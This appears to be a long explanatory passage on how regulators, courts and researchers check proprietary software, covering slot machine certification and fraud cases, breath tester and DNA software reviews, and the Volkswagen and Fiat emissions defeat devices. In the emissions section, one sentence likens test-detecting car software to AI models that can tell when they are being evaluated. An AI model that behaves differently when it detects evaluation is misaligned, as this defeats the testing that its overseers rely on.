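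Gaming Laboratories International (GLI) is a large private laboratory whose technical standards many regulators use as a starting point for their own. GLI's *Composite Submission Requirements Document* (2020) calls for all the source code, with comments clear enough for a reader who does not know the system's design. Any change to the program requires resubmitting all the source code.

Once a laboratory has certified the machine, the manufacturer applies to the Nevada Gaming Control Board. The board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) require a rule-by-rule account of how the machine complies, the mathematics of its payouts, and a deposit of at least $13,000 towards a review that costs $200 an hour. The board can ask for two working machines and take them apart. It then writes its own explanation of how the machine works, which the manufacturer must correct or confirm under penalty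 of perjury. Anyone who conceals a function at this stage risks prosecution as well as a failed application. The board's chair can revoke approval if the machine turns out to work differently.

The chair may also require a trial of up to 180 days in a casino. The manufacturer and the casino are not allowed to play the machine during the trial. The board waives the trial if at least ten of the machines have already run for 30 days somewhere with similar standards.

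### Calculating the payout

A Nevada machine must "theoretically" pay back at least 75 per cent of every type of bet it offers. Inspectors can calculate this rate from the odds. Suppose a machine has three reels, each with 20 equally likely stops. One stop on each reel shows a seven, three show bars, six show cherries and the rest are blank. The player bets 1 and wins only if all three symbols match.

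| Result | Combinations, out of 8,000 | Prize | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sevens | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Three bars | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 80 | 2,160 |
| Three cherries | 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 | 20 | 4,320 |
| All wins | 244 | – | 6,980 |

If each combination came up once, players would bet 8,000 and win back 6,980, or 87.25 per cent. An earlier version of GLI's requirements, GLI (2016), calls for the figures used to calculate such a table, including the order of symbols on each reel and the number of ways to win each prize.

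The calculation is correct only if the program follows it. Someone reading the code can check that it uses the same reels and prizes as the calculation and that nothing else affects the result. Nevada also prohibits machines from changing how they work based on how much they have paid out, so a program may not reduce payouts after a player wins a lot.

### Why playing the machine is a weak test

A tester could instead play the machine many times and average the results. But most spins win nothing and a few win a lot, so the average settles down slowly. The standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around their average, is about 8 bets per spin on the machine above. After *n* spins, the measured payout rate has a 95 per cent chance of being within 1.96 × 8/√*n* of the true rate. To get within one percentage point, or 0.01 of a bet, the tester needs

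*n* = (1.96 × 8 / 0.01)² ≈ 2.5 million spins.

At 600 spins an hour, day and night, this would take more than five months. A computer can simulate the spins much faster, but someone has to confirm that the simulation behaves like the real machine. This is why GLI asks for the source code of the program that collects its test data.

A rigged machine can also pay back the correct average. If the machine never showed three sevens but showed three bars 33 times in 8,000 instead of 27, it would still pay back 87 per cent. A tester would have to count each prize separately to notice the change.

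### Random and predictable at once

Many gambling machines pick their results with a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that calculates each number from the one before. A simple generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and take the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on, giving every number from 0 to 15 once before repeating. This sequence would pass a test that counts how often each number comes up, but anyone who knows the formula and sees one number can predict the rest.

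Laboratories use more demanding tests on far larger generators. For a game that draws five numbers between 1 and 49, GLI's example requires 51 million draws. The Indiana Administrative Code has required tests of whether each result depends on the one before, at a 99 per cent confidence level. These tests detect a generator that favours some numbers, but a predictable generator can pass them if its formula is complicated enough. Ordinary testing missed the fault in the version of Telnet described earlier for much the same reason.

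Code review can resolve questions that statistics leave open. *Gaming Device Control Programs*, the rules of the Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO), requires reviewers to account for every use of the random numbers, confirm that no routine changes or bypasses the result, and look for cheat code. Newly developed programs submitted since July 2020 must use a cryptographically strong generator, which means nobody can feasibly work out its future numbers from past ones. Ontario is less strict about who certifies the review. The supplier may authorise someone to do so, provided that person was not directly involved in developing the machine.

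A sound formula can still fail because of its seed, the number it starts from. In 1994 Daniel Corriveau won about 620,000 Canadian dollars at the Montreal casino by picking 19 of the 20 winning keno numbers three times in a row. The keno machine restarted from the same seed each day, so it repeated its draws. Ontario's rules on electronic lottery equipment, in AGCO's *Random Number Generator (RNG)*, now require a mechanism to stop anyone from determining the seeds. A reviewer who saw only the code might have missed the Montreal fault if it depended on how the casino switched the machine off and on.

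### Build matching in practice

Gambling inspectors do build matching with what the industry calls a digital signature, a short fingerprint of a file produced by a hash such as SHA-1. Changing even one character in the file changes the fingerprint completely. GLI compiles the submitted code itself, or watches the manufacturer do so, and compares the fingerprint of the result with that of the manufacturer's program. Even the date that a compiler writes into a file can cause a mismatch, so GLI's 2016 rules required manufacturers to supply a way to deal with such differences.

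The laboratory records the fingerprints in its report. In Nevada it must also attest that the code it reviewed produced software "materially identical" to the software it tested. An inspector in a casino can then compare an installed program's fingerprint with the approved list. BMM's training slides on casino inspections include this comparison alongside checks of seals, locks and camera coverage.

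This is much better than what was possible in the 2007 voting machine reviews, but it has weaknesses. Since 2017 researchers have been able to create two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. A dishonest manufacturer could in principle submit one and install the other, though nobody appears to have done this with a slot machine. Nevada's rules still name SHA-1 but let the chair approve other methods.

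An inspector who has a machine compute its own software's fingerprint must also trust the result, because a rigged program could simply store the approved fingerprint. A keyed check makes a stored fingerprint useless, because the inspector chooses a key on the spot and the machine must include it in the calculation. A program could still cheat by keeping a hidden copy of the approved software and computing the fingerprint from that. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's draft *Proposed Amendments to Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2025) called for both plain and keyed checks on demand. It also called for machines to check their own software whenever the power came back on or someone opened the door. The board put a revised standard into force with its *Adoption of Technical Standard 1* (2026).

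Nevada also controls changes to approved code, because approving one version would achieve little if manufacturers could freely replace it. Three of its four routes for changes allow new code into use before a laboratory has certified it.

| Type of change | Needed before use | Laboratory's role |
|---|---|---|
| Standard change | Board approval | Certifies the change before the board sees it |
| Emergency fix for cheating or a malfunction | The chair's approval | Receives the change within 15 days of approval |
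| Minor change to a regulated function, online gambling only | Board approval | Certification due within 180 days |
| Change without regulatory effect, online gambling only | Notice to the board | Certification due within 180 days |

The faster routes let manufacturers repair faults quickly, which voting machine makers often could not do. But an online system may run for up to six months on a program that no laboratory has compared with the source code, with a fingerprint supplied by the manufacturer.

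### American Coin and Ron Harris

In 1989 Nevada regulators accused American Coin, which operated video poker and keno machines around Las Vegas, of programming them to avoid the top prizes. An informant had exposed the scheme, and the company lost its licence. Larry Volk, who wrote the rigged software and was expected to testify, was shot dead in 1990.

Players had little chance of noticing. A royal flush, the top hand in video poker, comes up about once in 40,000 hands, so even a regular player may never see one. A tester could have caught the trick by playing enough hands, since a fair machine would go 120,000 hands without a royal flush only about 5 per cent of the time. Anyone reading the rigged code would have had a better chance of catching it, because the code had to contain an instruction to avoid the winning hand. But if a company submits a fair program and installs a different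 one, only a check of the machines in use will reveal the switch. Nevada's current rules address the trick by requiring each card to be as likely as in a real deck, unless the machine discloses the difference.

Ron Harris abused the inspection system. He worked for the Control Board, where he looked for flaws and cheating in gambling software. In the early 1990s he reportedly altered the board's own testing equipment so that his colleagues installed his code on slot machines while checking them. The machines then paid a jackpot to anyone who inserted coins in a particular sequence.

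Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find a secret sequence of bets. If a player can bet one to five coins at a time, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, possible sequences of ten bets. Reading the approved source code would not have helped either, because Harris added his code later. Build matching should have found it, but he had altered the equipment inspectors used to check the machines. A second inspector with separately built equipment would have had a better chance of finding it.

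Harris also used his access to a keno game's code to write a program that predicted its draws. In January 1995 an accomplice won $100,000 at an Atlantic City casino. Staff became suspicious when he tried to collect the money, and investigators traced the scheme to Harris, who went to prison. A reviewer could have seen from the code that the draws were predictable, but Harris, who did see it, had no intention of reporting it.

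Nevada now requires laboratories to investigate employees' backgrounds and have colleagues review each other's work. These rules make it harder for one person to control every check. But confidential code is valuable to cheats, and each additional laboratory gives more people access to it.

### Eddie Tipton's three days

Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran games for lotteries across the United States, and he wrote software that drew winning numbers. According to a news report quoted in *Hacking Lottery Machines* (Schneier, 2016), investigators alleged that Tipton's code let him predict the draws on three dates each year, but only after the machine had passed a security audit. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017.

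Suppose auditors had tested the generator on 20 randomly chosen days. The chance that a given day is not one of the three is 362/365, so the chance of hitting at least one of them is

1 − (362/365)²⁰ ≈ 15 per cent.

Testers would have needed about 363 random days for a 95 per cent chance of triggering the code. The real number is higher, because the code also required the draw to take place on a Wednesday or Saturday after eight in the evening. Counting only those weekdays cuts the chance in 20 days of testing to about 5 per cent, and tests during office hours would never have triggered it.

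Auditors could have changed the machine's clock and run it through every hour of a year. But they would have had to suspect that the trigger was a date rather than, say, a sequence of coins. The same problem arises with cars that behave differently when they detect an emissions test.

An unusual prize claim led investigators to Tipton. In December 2011, shortly before the deadline, a lawyer tried to collect a year-old $16.5 million Iowa prize on behalf of a trust in Belize. The lottery refused to pay without knowing who had bought the ticket. In 2014, investigators released a shop's security video of the purchase, and people who knew Tipton recognised him. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2015, before anyone had found the code. The Iowa generator's contents had been erased, but forensic analysts later recovered the altered software from a similar machine that Wisconsin had kept.

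Public accounts don't make clear whether Tipton added the code after the audit or whether it was already there, dormant, when the auditors examined the software. If he added it later, build matching before each draw would have revealed the change. If it was already there, the fingerprint would have matched, and only a careful reading of the code could have found it. The altered code was in a library, a separate file that the main drawing program used, so a review of the main program alone would have missed it. Under GLI's current procedure, reviewers read and fingerprint both kinds of file.

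Either method was easier for Tipton to defeat because he wrote the software, was responsible for its security, and had access to the machines. His scheme lasted several years and covered draws in several states, so someone outside his organisation who made periodic checks would have had many chances to catch him.

### Gangs that predicted slot machines

In June 2014 a casino in St. Louis noticed that over a few days several slot machines had paid out far more than they took in, without awarding any large jackpots. Security recordings showed a man holding his phone close to the screen while he played, leaving, and returning later to win. He worked for a St. Petersburg group that *Wired* magazine described in 2017.

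The group had apparently studied old machines to learn the formulas in their generators. A player filmed a couple of dozen spins and sent the video to colleagues, who worked out where the machine was in its sequence. His phone then vibrated a fraction of a second before he needed to press the button. He did not alter the machine, so its software would still have matched the approved fingerprint. In 2011, engineers at Novomatic, an Austrian manufacturer, had similarly found nothing wrong with machines that were paying out improbably large sums in Europe.

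In this case the problem appeared in the casinos' accounts, and the code would have shown its cause. A specialist reading the formula could have seen that it was predictable, but inspectors who followed the rules might still have approved the machine if the rules required only that its numbers pass statistical tests. Ontario's requirement for cryptographic strength closes this gap for new programs, but casinos may keep older machines for many years.

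### What inspectors catch

Routine code inspection uncovered none of these frauds. But this is a biased sample, because a fraud that inspectors stop before approval would probably not become a public scandal.

Nevada's laboratories must tell the board about every issue they found during testing and how it was resolved. These reports would be ideal data for judging the system, but they go to the manufacturer and the board, and the laboratories must keep certification information confidential. *Regulation 14* allows but does not require the chair to publish a list of machines whose approval he has revoked, and it does not require public figures on faults caught before approval. Outsiders can see in detail what inspectors are supposed to do, but they have little basis for estimating how often inspection catches a serious fault.

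The case for the system therefore depends heavily on deterrence. A manufacturer cannot sell in Nevada without a licence, and revoking a machine's approval takes effect even if the manufacturer appeals. Manufacturers have three business days to report a machine that no longer meets the rules. The state can also require companies to end their contracts with an outside programmer it considers unsuitable. It can withdraw approval from machines containing that programmer's work if the same concerns apply to the machines.

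An established manufacturer also has little to gain from rigging a machine in secret. The example machine keeps almost 13 per cent of all bets, and the law would let it keep 25. A company that wants more from players can submit a new payout table for approval without risking its licence. These incentives did not deter American Coin from cheating, and they are weaker still for employees like Harris and Tipton, who stood to gain personally while the damage fell mostly on others.

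Casinos also monitor their machines, but only for paying out too much, which is how the St. Louis casino spotted the gang. A machine that secretly pays too little makes money for its casino, and players can hardly measure the difference themselves. Players therefore depend mainly on the code review and the payout calculation, whose results they cannot see.

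## Breath testers and DNA software: code opened by courts

A defendant in an American court can ask a judge for the code of a machine that produced evidence against him. In New Jersey, anyone who drives with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 per cent or more is guilty of drunk driving, so the number on a breath tester's printout can be enough to convict. A lawyer can question the officer who ran the test. The closest equivalent for the program that computed the number is to have an expert read its code.

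Judges usually want some reason to think the code matters, which is hard for defendants to give without seeing it. Bellovin's *More on Access to Alcohol Breath Tester Source Code* (2009) describes a Minnesota case in which an appeals court refused defendants access to code that the state owned, because they had not shown that it might relate to their guilt or innocence.

### The terms of a protective order

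A judge who grants access normally issues a protective order, which controls who may read the code, where and with what tools they may read it, and what they may reveal. Lawyers in *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, argued over such terms for months. Prosecutors had used TrueAllele, a DNA program made by Cybergenetics, to link Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask that police found after a shooting. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) sets out the terms each side proposed.

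| | Cybergenetics' first offer | The defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who may read | An expert with no stake in competing software | The same |
| Conditions | At a time and place the company chose, under supervision and on video | On a stand-alone computer that the company supplied |
| Tools | Pen and paper, with all notes handed to the company | Any necessary software, and screenshots of relevant lines |
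| Penalty for a breach | An automatic $1 million, plus liability for other losses | Civil and criminal sanctions from the court |

Cybergenetics later let the expert keep his notes but insisted on most of its other conditions. Nathaniel Adams, the engineer Pickett's lawyers hired, objected that he could not inspect the program rigorously without compiling and running it. He also needed to consult biologists and statisticians, which a ban on email would have made difficult. Both sides were willing to exclude competitors, so most of the disagreement was about whether the expert could do his job.

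Reviewers and companies also disagree about what reviewers may say afterwards. Criminal Legal News' *Clash Between Closed Source Forensic Tools and Confrontation Clause* describes how two software engineers working for the defence reviewed Draeger's Alcotest 9510 breath tester. Their preliminary report said that the device could return an inflated reading under some conditions, and could print a result, with no warning, when it was too warm to work properly. After they distributed the report at a conference, Draeger accused them of breaching the protective order and they stopped, so outsiders have only an unfinished review to judge.

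### Thousands of warnings about the Alcotest

The best-documented review concerns an older Draeger model, the Alcotest 7110, which twenty people facing drunk-driving charges in New Jersey challenged in *State v. Chun*. Draeger refused to disclose the source code, so a retired judge held four months of hearings without it and found the device reliable in February 2007. Draeger then joined the case, and the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a review of the code. A 2007 order from the court limited the question to whether the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests. The two sides could not agree on a reviewer, so each hired its own.

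Base One Technologies, which reviewed the code for the defence, reported 19,400 potential errors, according to *Summary of the Software House Findings for the Source Code* by Levow, one of the defence lawyers. A program called Lint had flagged three out of every five lines. SysTest Labs, which reviewed the code for Draeger, agreed that it followed no defined standard but saw no sign that anyone had meant to produce false results.

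Lint flags patterns that often cause errors, such as using a variable before giving it a value, but it can't determine whether a pattern does harm in a given program. After Schneier's *Software Problems with a Breath Alcohol Detector* publicised the findings in 2009, one reader replied that almost any sizable program would produce a similar number of warnings. Another thought the number was fair evidence of doubt, because the prosecution has to prove its case and so should have to show that the warnings are harmless. That argument has some force, but it would rule out nearly all software, including programs that give correct results.

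In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court examined four issues and concluded that only one could produce a wrong result.

### The fault that could convict someone

The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell, which reacts chemically with alcohol. Two breaths give four readings. If these differ too much, the driver gives a third breath, bringing the total to six readings. The program should then discard any breath that disagrees with the others and report the lowest remaining reading, truncated to two decimal places.

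Draeger's programmer had reserved enough memory for only four readings. When there were six, the program overwrote the second breath's fuel cell reading, an error called a buffer overflow. If that reading was the lowest, the program reported the next lowest instead. These invented readings show how the error could matter:

| Breath | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.094 | 0.093 |
| Second | 0.083 | 0.079 |
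| Third | 0.083 | 0.082 |

The first breath reading differs from the other two, so the correct result is 0.079, which the device should print as 0.07. The faulty program would skip that reading and print 0.08, making the driver guilty.

Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, found this error while examining the code for the court-ordered review, so it counts as a surfaced problem. The programmer, Brian Shaffer, admitted the error. Tests with solutions of known strength had shown the device to be accurate, but they would have exposed the overflow only if someone had simulated breath samples that disagreed and made the right reading the lowest.

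The printouts still listed all six readings correctly, so the court ordered prosecutors to use a worksheet to recalculate the result in every pending case that involved a third breath. It also ordered the state to have the software corrected and required future printouts to show the software version, which lets a defendant identify the code to ask about.

The other three issues were less serious. Draeger had switched off a feature that detects catastrophic errors, but the experts mostly agreed that the machine would freeze rather than print a false result. The court ordered the feature restored.

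Levow also complained in the summary that the program averaged its infrared measurements wrongly. The program averaged the first two, then averaged each new measurement with the running result. Levow thought this gave the first measurement the most weight, and Bellovin and colleagues repeated the mistake. In fact the last measurement gets the most weight, since with four measurements the weights are 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The court accepted the method because the last part of a breath comes from deepest in the lungs and best reflects the alcohol in the blood.

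The fourth issue shows that reviewers can miss code that changes the evidence. Near the end of his testimony, Shaffer revealed that the program sometimes raised the fuel cell reading, because an ageing cell reads too low. The increase could be as much as a quarter of the difference between the infrared and fuel cell readings. With an infrared reading of 0.090 and a fuel cell reading of 0.082, for example, the program could add 0.002. Neither side's reviewers had noticed this adjustment. The court found it scientifically sound, but ordered calibration twice a year instead of once. The court also expressed confidence that the review had revealed the code's errors, which is hard to share given what both sides' reviewers had missed.

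### Problems outside the code review

The state's decision to double the difference allowed between readings may have affected more drivers than the overflow did. It meant that the device required a third breath less often. In the court's example, the readings were 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084, which average 0.086. Under the proper limit, each reading has to be within 0.005 of the average, so 0.080 is too low and the driver should get another test. The doubled limit accepts all four readings.

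The court compared results from a town that used the original limit with results from a county that used the doubled limit, where third breaths had almost disappeared. It barred prosecutors in pending cases from relying on two-breath results that failed the proper limit. The comparison used test data, so it could have revealed the change without anyone reading the code.

Defendants returned to court in 2013, arguing that the state had not made the software revisions. Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013) reports that the court rejected the challenge and again called the test reliable. The ruling does not show that anyone had corrected the overflow.

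In 2018 the New Jersey Supreme Court dealt with a case in which a police sergeant had skipped a temperature check when calibrating Alcotests, which cast doubt on more than 20,000 tests. Reading the code could not have revealed this. In *Pickett*, two computer scientists told the court about thousands of faults in breath testers' code, and also that judges in Massachusetts and New Jersey had thrown out more than 30,000 breath tests in a year. But most of those tests were thrown out because of poor calibration and oversight.

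Other states have not simply adopted New Jersey's conclusions. According to *Commonwealth v. Ananias*, the highest court in Massachusetts held in 2015 that the *Chun* review did not settle whether the same device was reliable there. In Washington State, judges suppressed results from the Alcotest 9510 in 2022 because its program cut off extra decimal places in an average that the state's rules said to round. Kitsap County District Court's *Dräger Order & Findings* collects documents from the dispute. The state's supreme court reversed the judges' decision in April 2024, holding that the machine did not have to do the calculation itself. As in *Chun*, someone could redo the calculation from the recorded readings.

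### New York's undisclosed change

DNA software is harder to check by hand. When several people have touched a gun, their genetic variants overlap and the laboratory may fail to detect some of them. Programs for such mixtures calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the laboratory's data if the suspect contributed DNA, divided by the probability of the same data if an unrelated person did instead. A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution and one below 1 supports the defence. The program calculates a ratio for each location it examines on the DNA and multiplies these ratios to get the overall result.

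New York City's crime laboratory, part of the Office of Chief Medical Examiner, began using its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), in 2011. The lab used FST in about 1,350 cases and for years refused to let defence experts see the code, even under a protective order. In 2016 federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the lab to give the defence access to the code in Kevin Johnson's gun possession case. FST had given ratios of 156 for the DNA on one gun and 66 million for the other.

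Adams, who later worked on *Pickett*, was one of the reviewers who found the function, mentioned earlier, that dropped genetic locations without notice. It dropped a location when the frequencies of the variants detected there added up to at least 97 per cent in any of four reference populations.

Suppose four locations give ratios of 10, 5, 4 and 0.1. Their product is 20, which the laboratory would call "moderate" support for the prosecution. If the program discarded the last location, the only one that favours the suspect, the product would rise to 200, or "strong" support. If it discarded the first instead, the product would fall to 2. The rule could therefore hurt or help a defendant.

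The laboratory had added the function within months of introducing FST, after finding a problem with the program's mathematics. It ran what it called a performance check but did not repeat its full validation study or tell the state commission that had approved FST. A laboratory official later said the change had not affected the program's methodology and so did not need to be reported.

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues tested that claim in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* by running FST with and without the function on the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's validation study. The function discarded data in 104 of them, or 24 per cent. When they compared 40 of the affected mixtures with the DNA of 700 people who had not contributed to them, the function skewed results towards wrongly including those people. They found no evidence that the laboratory had meant to disadvantage the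 defence.

Their test was possible because the code had become public. Caproni's original order barred lawyers and experts from discussing it, but she lifted the order in October 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. The laboratory did not oppose the request. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, the laboratory dismissed Adams's criticisms as cosmetic and maintained that FST's calculations were reliable.

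The function discarded data in 24 per cent of the test mixtures, which seems too significant a change to leave undisclosed. But that figure does not show how often the function changed a result enough to matter to a jury. Adams and two defence lawyers helped write the study, though others can check their work against the published code. No recalculation of all the real cases appears to be public, so the laboratory's claim that its results held up is neither confirmed nor refuted for most defendants.

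The laboratory had replaced FST with a program called STRmix at the start of 2017. Defence groups credit the code review for the change, but a Brooklyn judge had already rejected FST results in two cases in 2014, before any outside expert had read the code.

### TrueAllele and the trade secret argument

In *Pickett*, Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, argued that his company's code was a trade secret, valuable to at least ten groups with similar software. He also argued that the code was irrelevant because more than thirty validation studies and publications supported TrueAllele and defence experts could test the program online. He added that one person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to get through its 170,000 lines.

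Courts had accepted the trade secret claims of TrueAllele's maker in more than ten earlier cases, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. New Jersey's attorney general also argued that a scientific method does not have to be infallible to be admissible, and that the defence could raise its concerns in cross-examination.

The most serious of these arguments relies on validation studies, because they compare the program's answers with mixtures of known composition. But critics told the court that current or former Cybergenetics employees or law enforcement agencies had been involved in 35 of 36 studies, and that all the studies predated the version used on Pickett's evidence. The history of FST supports the concern about versions, because the laboratory changed that program after validating it. Correct results on some mixtures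 also do not guarantee correct results on others.

Perlin's estimate of reading time is less persuasive. California's voting machine reviewers assumed a rate of a hundred lines an hour, and at that rate one person could read the code in less than a year.

In February 2021 the appeals court ruled for Pickett. It accepted that the code was a trade secret but said such protection exists to stop competitors from stealing information, which a protective order could do. Associated Press (2021) reported that penalties for breaching the order could include contempt charges and suspension of a lawyer's licence. The court also rejected the earlier rulings as a "house of cards" (quoted in Criminal Legal News, *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code*) because later judges had relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision without examining its reasoning.

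Defendants must still show a "particularized need". A judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including any expert support; how specific the request is; how an order could protect the company; and any other relevant facts. This test is easier to meet than Minnesota's early requirement of a link to guilt, because an expert can explain why the code matters before reading it.

The ruling did not find TrueAllele unreliable, and no fault in its code appears to have become public as a result. By contrast, New York's highest court accepted TrueAllele evidence in *People v. Wakefield* in 2022, although the defence had not seen the code.

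### The STRmix errors

The *Pickett* judges also cited STRmix, writing that analysts found coding errors in it in 2015 after its makers had to reveal the code. In a brief, the computer scientists Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews (lead author of the FST study) reported at least thirteen coding faults. One fault affected sixty criminal cases in Queensland, Australia, and the laboratory issued new likelihood ratios in twenty-four of them. These case counts are much more informative than the number of faults because they show how much an error affected real evidence.

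The brief said that these errors came to light only when someone independently examined the code. STRmix (2021) responded that some of what the *Pickett* briefs said about its program was incorrect. It is unclear who first noticed the Queensland error or whether they needed the code to find it. A laboratory might have found it by checking a result by hand. The error was real and led to corrections, but without better evidence of how it was found, it does not count as a problem revealed by a court order.

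## Car software: emissions tests and unintended acceleration

Engineers measured the exhaust from Volkswagen's diesel cars and found that the cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. They did not need the code to discover this, although the software was later found to be the cause. Code mattered more in the dispute over Toyotas that sped up without warning, but two teams that read the software of the same model came to different conclusions.

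### The duty to declare emissions software

Carmakers cannot sell a model in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has certified that it meets emissions limits. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues separate approvals for California. The federal application must describe every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any part of the design, including software, that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts or switches off the emissions controls in response. The manufacturer must list what each device senses and justify the device, according to a briefing by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2016).

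Such a device may legally weaken the emissions controls in order to start the engine or prevent damage. If it weakens them in normal driving without an accepted reason, it is an illegal "defeat device".

Volkswagen left the software it used to cheat on emissions tests off the list. According to the facts it agreed with the Justice Department when it pleaded guilty in 2017, supervisors realised in 2006 that they could not build a diesel car that met new American limits on nitrogen oxides and still appealed to buyers, so they turned to software. It ran the emissions controls fully during official tests and cut them back on the road. When some engineers objected, a supervisor told them to go ahead and not get caught. Employees then described the emissions system to both regulators in detail without mentioning the software.

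The regulators had asked for a description instead of the code. They could check it only against the test results, which looked fine.

### Measurements on the road

In an official test, the car runs on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. European researchers had found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road, so the ICCT commissioned similar measurements in the United States. West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 for the work and received about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

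For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on five Californian routes. Their report did not name the cars, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that the two with the highest emissions were Volkswagens. The third was a BMW. The table gives average nitrogen oxide emissions as multiples of the federal limit.

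| Test | Volkswagen that traps nitrogen oxides | Volkswagen that treats exhaust with urea | BMW that treats exhaust with urea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles motorway | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Central Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 35 | 16 | 10 |
| Central San Diego | 34 | 16 | – |
| Central San Francisco | – | 19 | 1.2 |
| Official city test, in the laboratory | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |

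The team also drove the second Volkswagen nearly 4,000 km, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. It averaged six times the limit.

Thompson and colleagues took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that the Volkswagens had no malfunction. They could only guess why the readings were high on the road, suggesting, for example, that one car's catalyst was too small or that the car was saving urea.

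CARB, working with EPA, ran more tests and questioned Volkswagen for over a year. Its employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and offered repairs. The regulators then threatened not to certify the company's 2016 models, which gave them the kind of leverage California had over voting machine makers. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars controlled emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. Two weeks later, Volkswagen formally admitted using a defeat device. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties over about 590,000 vehicles, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

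In CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, both regulators credited the university with raising the question. But Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the university team, wrote that "serendipity played a major role" in the discovery.

### How the software recognised a test

Two years after the admission, Contag, Li and colleagues explained the mechanism in *How They Did It*. They worked without the source code, analysing installed programs that they got from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify engines. Bosch made the engine computer, and they also used its technical documents, which the enthusiasts had traded online.

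The software starts in test mode if temperatures and air pressure are within ordinary limits. It then compares the car's progress with the official tests, roughly like this:

```
test_mode = true
while engine_running:
    for test in known_tests:
        if distance < lowest(test, time) or distance > highest(test, time):
            rule_out(test)
    if all_ruled_out(known_tests):
        test_mode = false
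```

The American city test, for example, covers about 5.8 km in its first 505 seconds. A car travelling steadily at 110 km/h would cover more than 15 km in that time, so the software would rule out that test for the rest of the trip. Once the software has ruled out every test, it switches to road mode.

Software that detects emissions tests can mistake ordinary driving for one. In 2012 some cars broke down, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that they had stayed in test mode too long, which strained the exhaust system. The engineers made the software also check the steering wheel, which drivers don't turn when a car is tested on rollers. In the version that Contag and colleagues reconstructed, the software ruled out some of the tests if the wheel was held more than 20 degrees off centre for over a second. Volkswagen put the change into cars already on the road and told regulators and customers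 that it was an improvement.

A reader of Bosch's documentation could easily have missed all this. In one document, the diagram is on page 3,102 of 8,771, under the name "customer-specific acoustic condition".

Contag and colleagues wrote a tool to search for such comparisons automatically. It successfully analysed 924 programs, typically in under two minutes each, and found the test detector in 406. In 73 of those, the settings switched off every test profile. Bosch seems to have written the code while the carmakers chose the settings, so someone who inspected only the source code could not have told which cars cheated.

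### Discovering a fault and explaining it

Road measurements revealed the excess pollution, and the software showed its cause. This ruled out the innocent explanations that the university team had suggested, and investigators learned what to look for in other cars. But a disclosure mandate did not uncover the pollution. The duty to declare software had failed for years, though it made it illegal to leave software undeclared and so helped regulators punish the omission.

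Regulators with the code might have found the cheating earlier, but only if they had suspected it. The tool worked quickly because its makers already knew what Volkswagen had done, and it would have missed the timer that the same researchers found by hand in the Fiat 500X. That car's software cleans the nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine has run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as an official test. Bosch's documents label the two modes "homologation", meaning official approval, and "real driving". Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a test.

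Repeating the official tests on rollers would not have exposed either device. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," said Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, in a release from UC San Diego. Other roller tests could still help. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group, found on rollers that the Fiat 500X exceeded emissions limits. Predictable tests give software something to recognise, as with Tipton's lottery dates or AI models that can tell when someone is evaluating them. General Motors had exploited this in the early 1990s, when its Cadillacs used a more polluting fuel mixture with the air conditioning on because official tests ran with it off. The company paid an $11 million fine.

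### Less predictable tests and fuller declarations

A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it would also screen cars for defeat devices, under driving conditions it did not announce in advance. This screening led it to accuse Fiat Chrysler in January 2017 of failing to declare at least eight emissions functions in about 104,000 vehicles. The company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2022.

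Europe also banned defeat devices, but its rules before 2016 did not require a list like the American one. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, according to an article from the University of Michigan. About 90 per cent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard. Many manufacturers argued that the law allowed them to reduce emissions controls to protect the engine.

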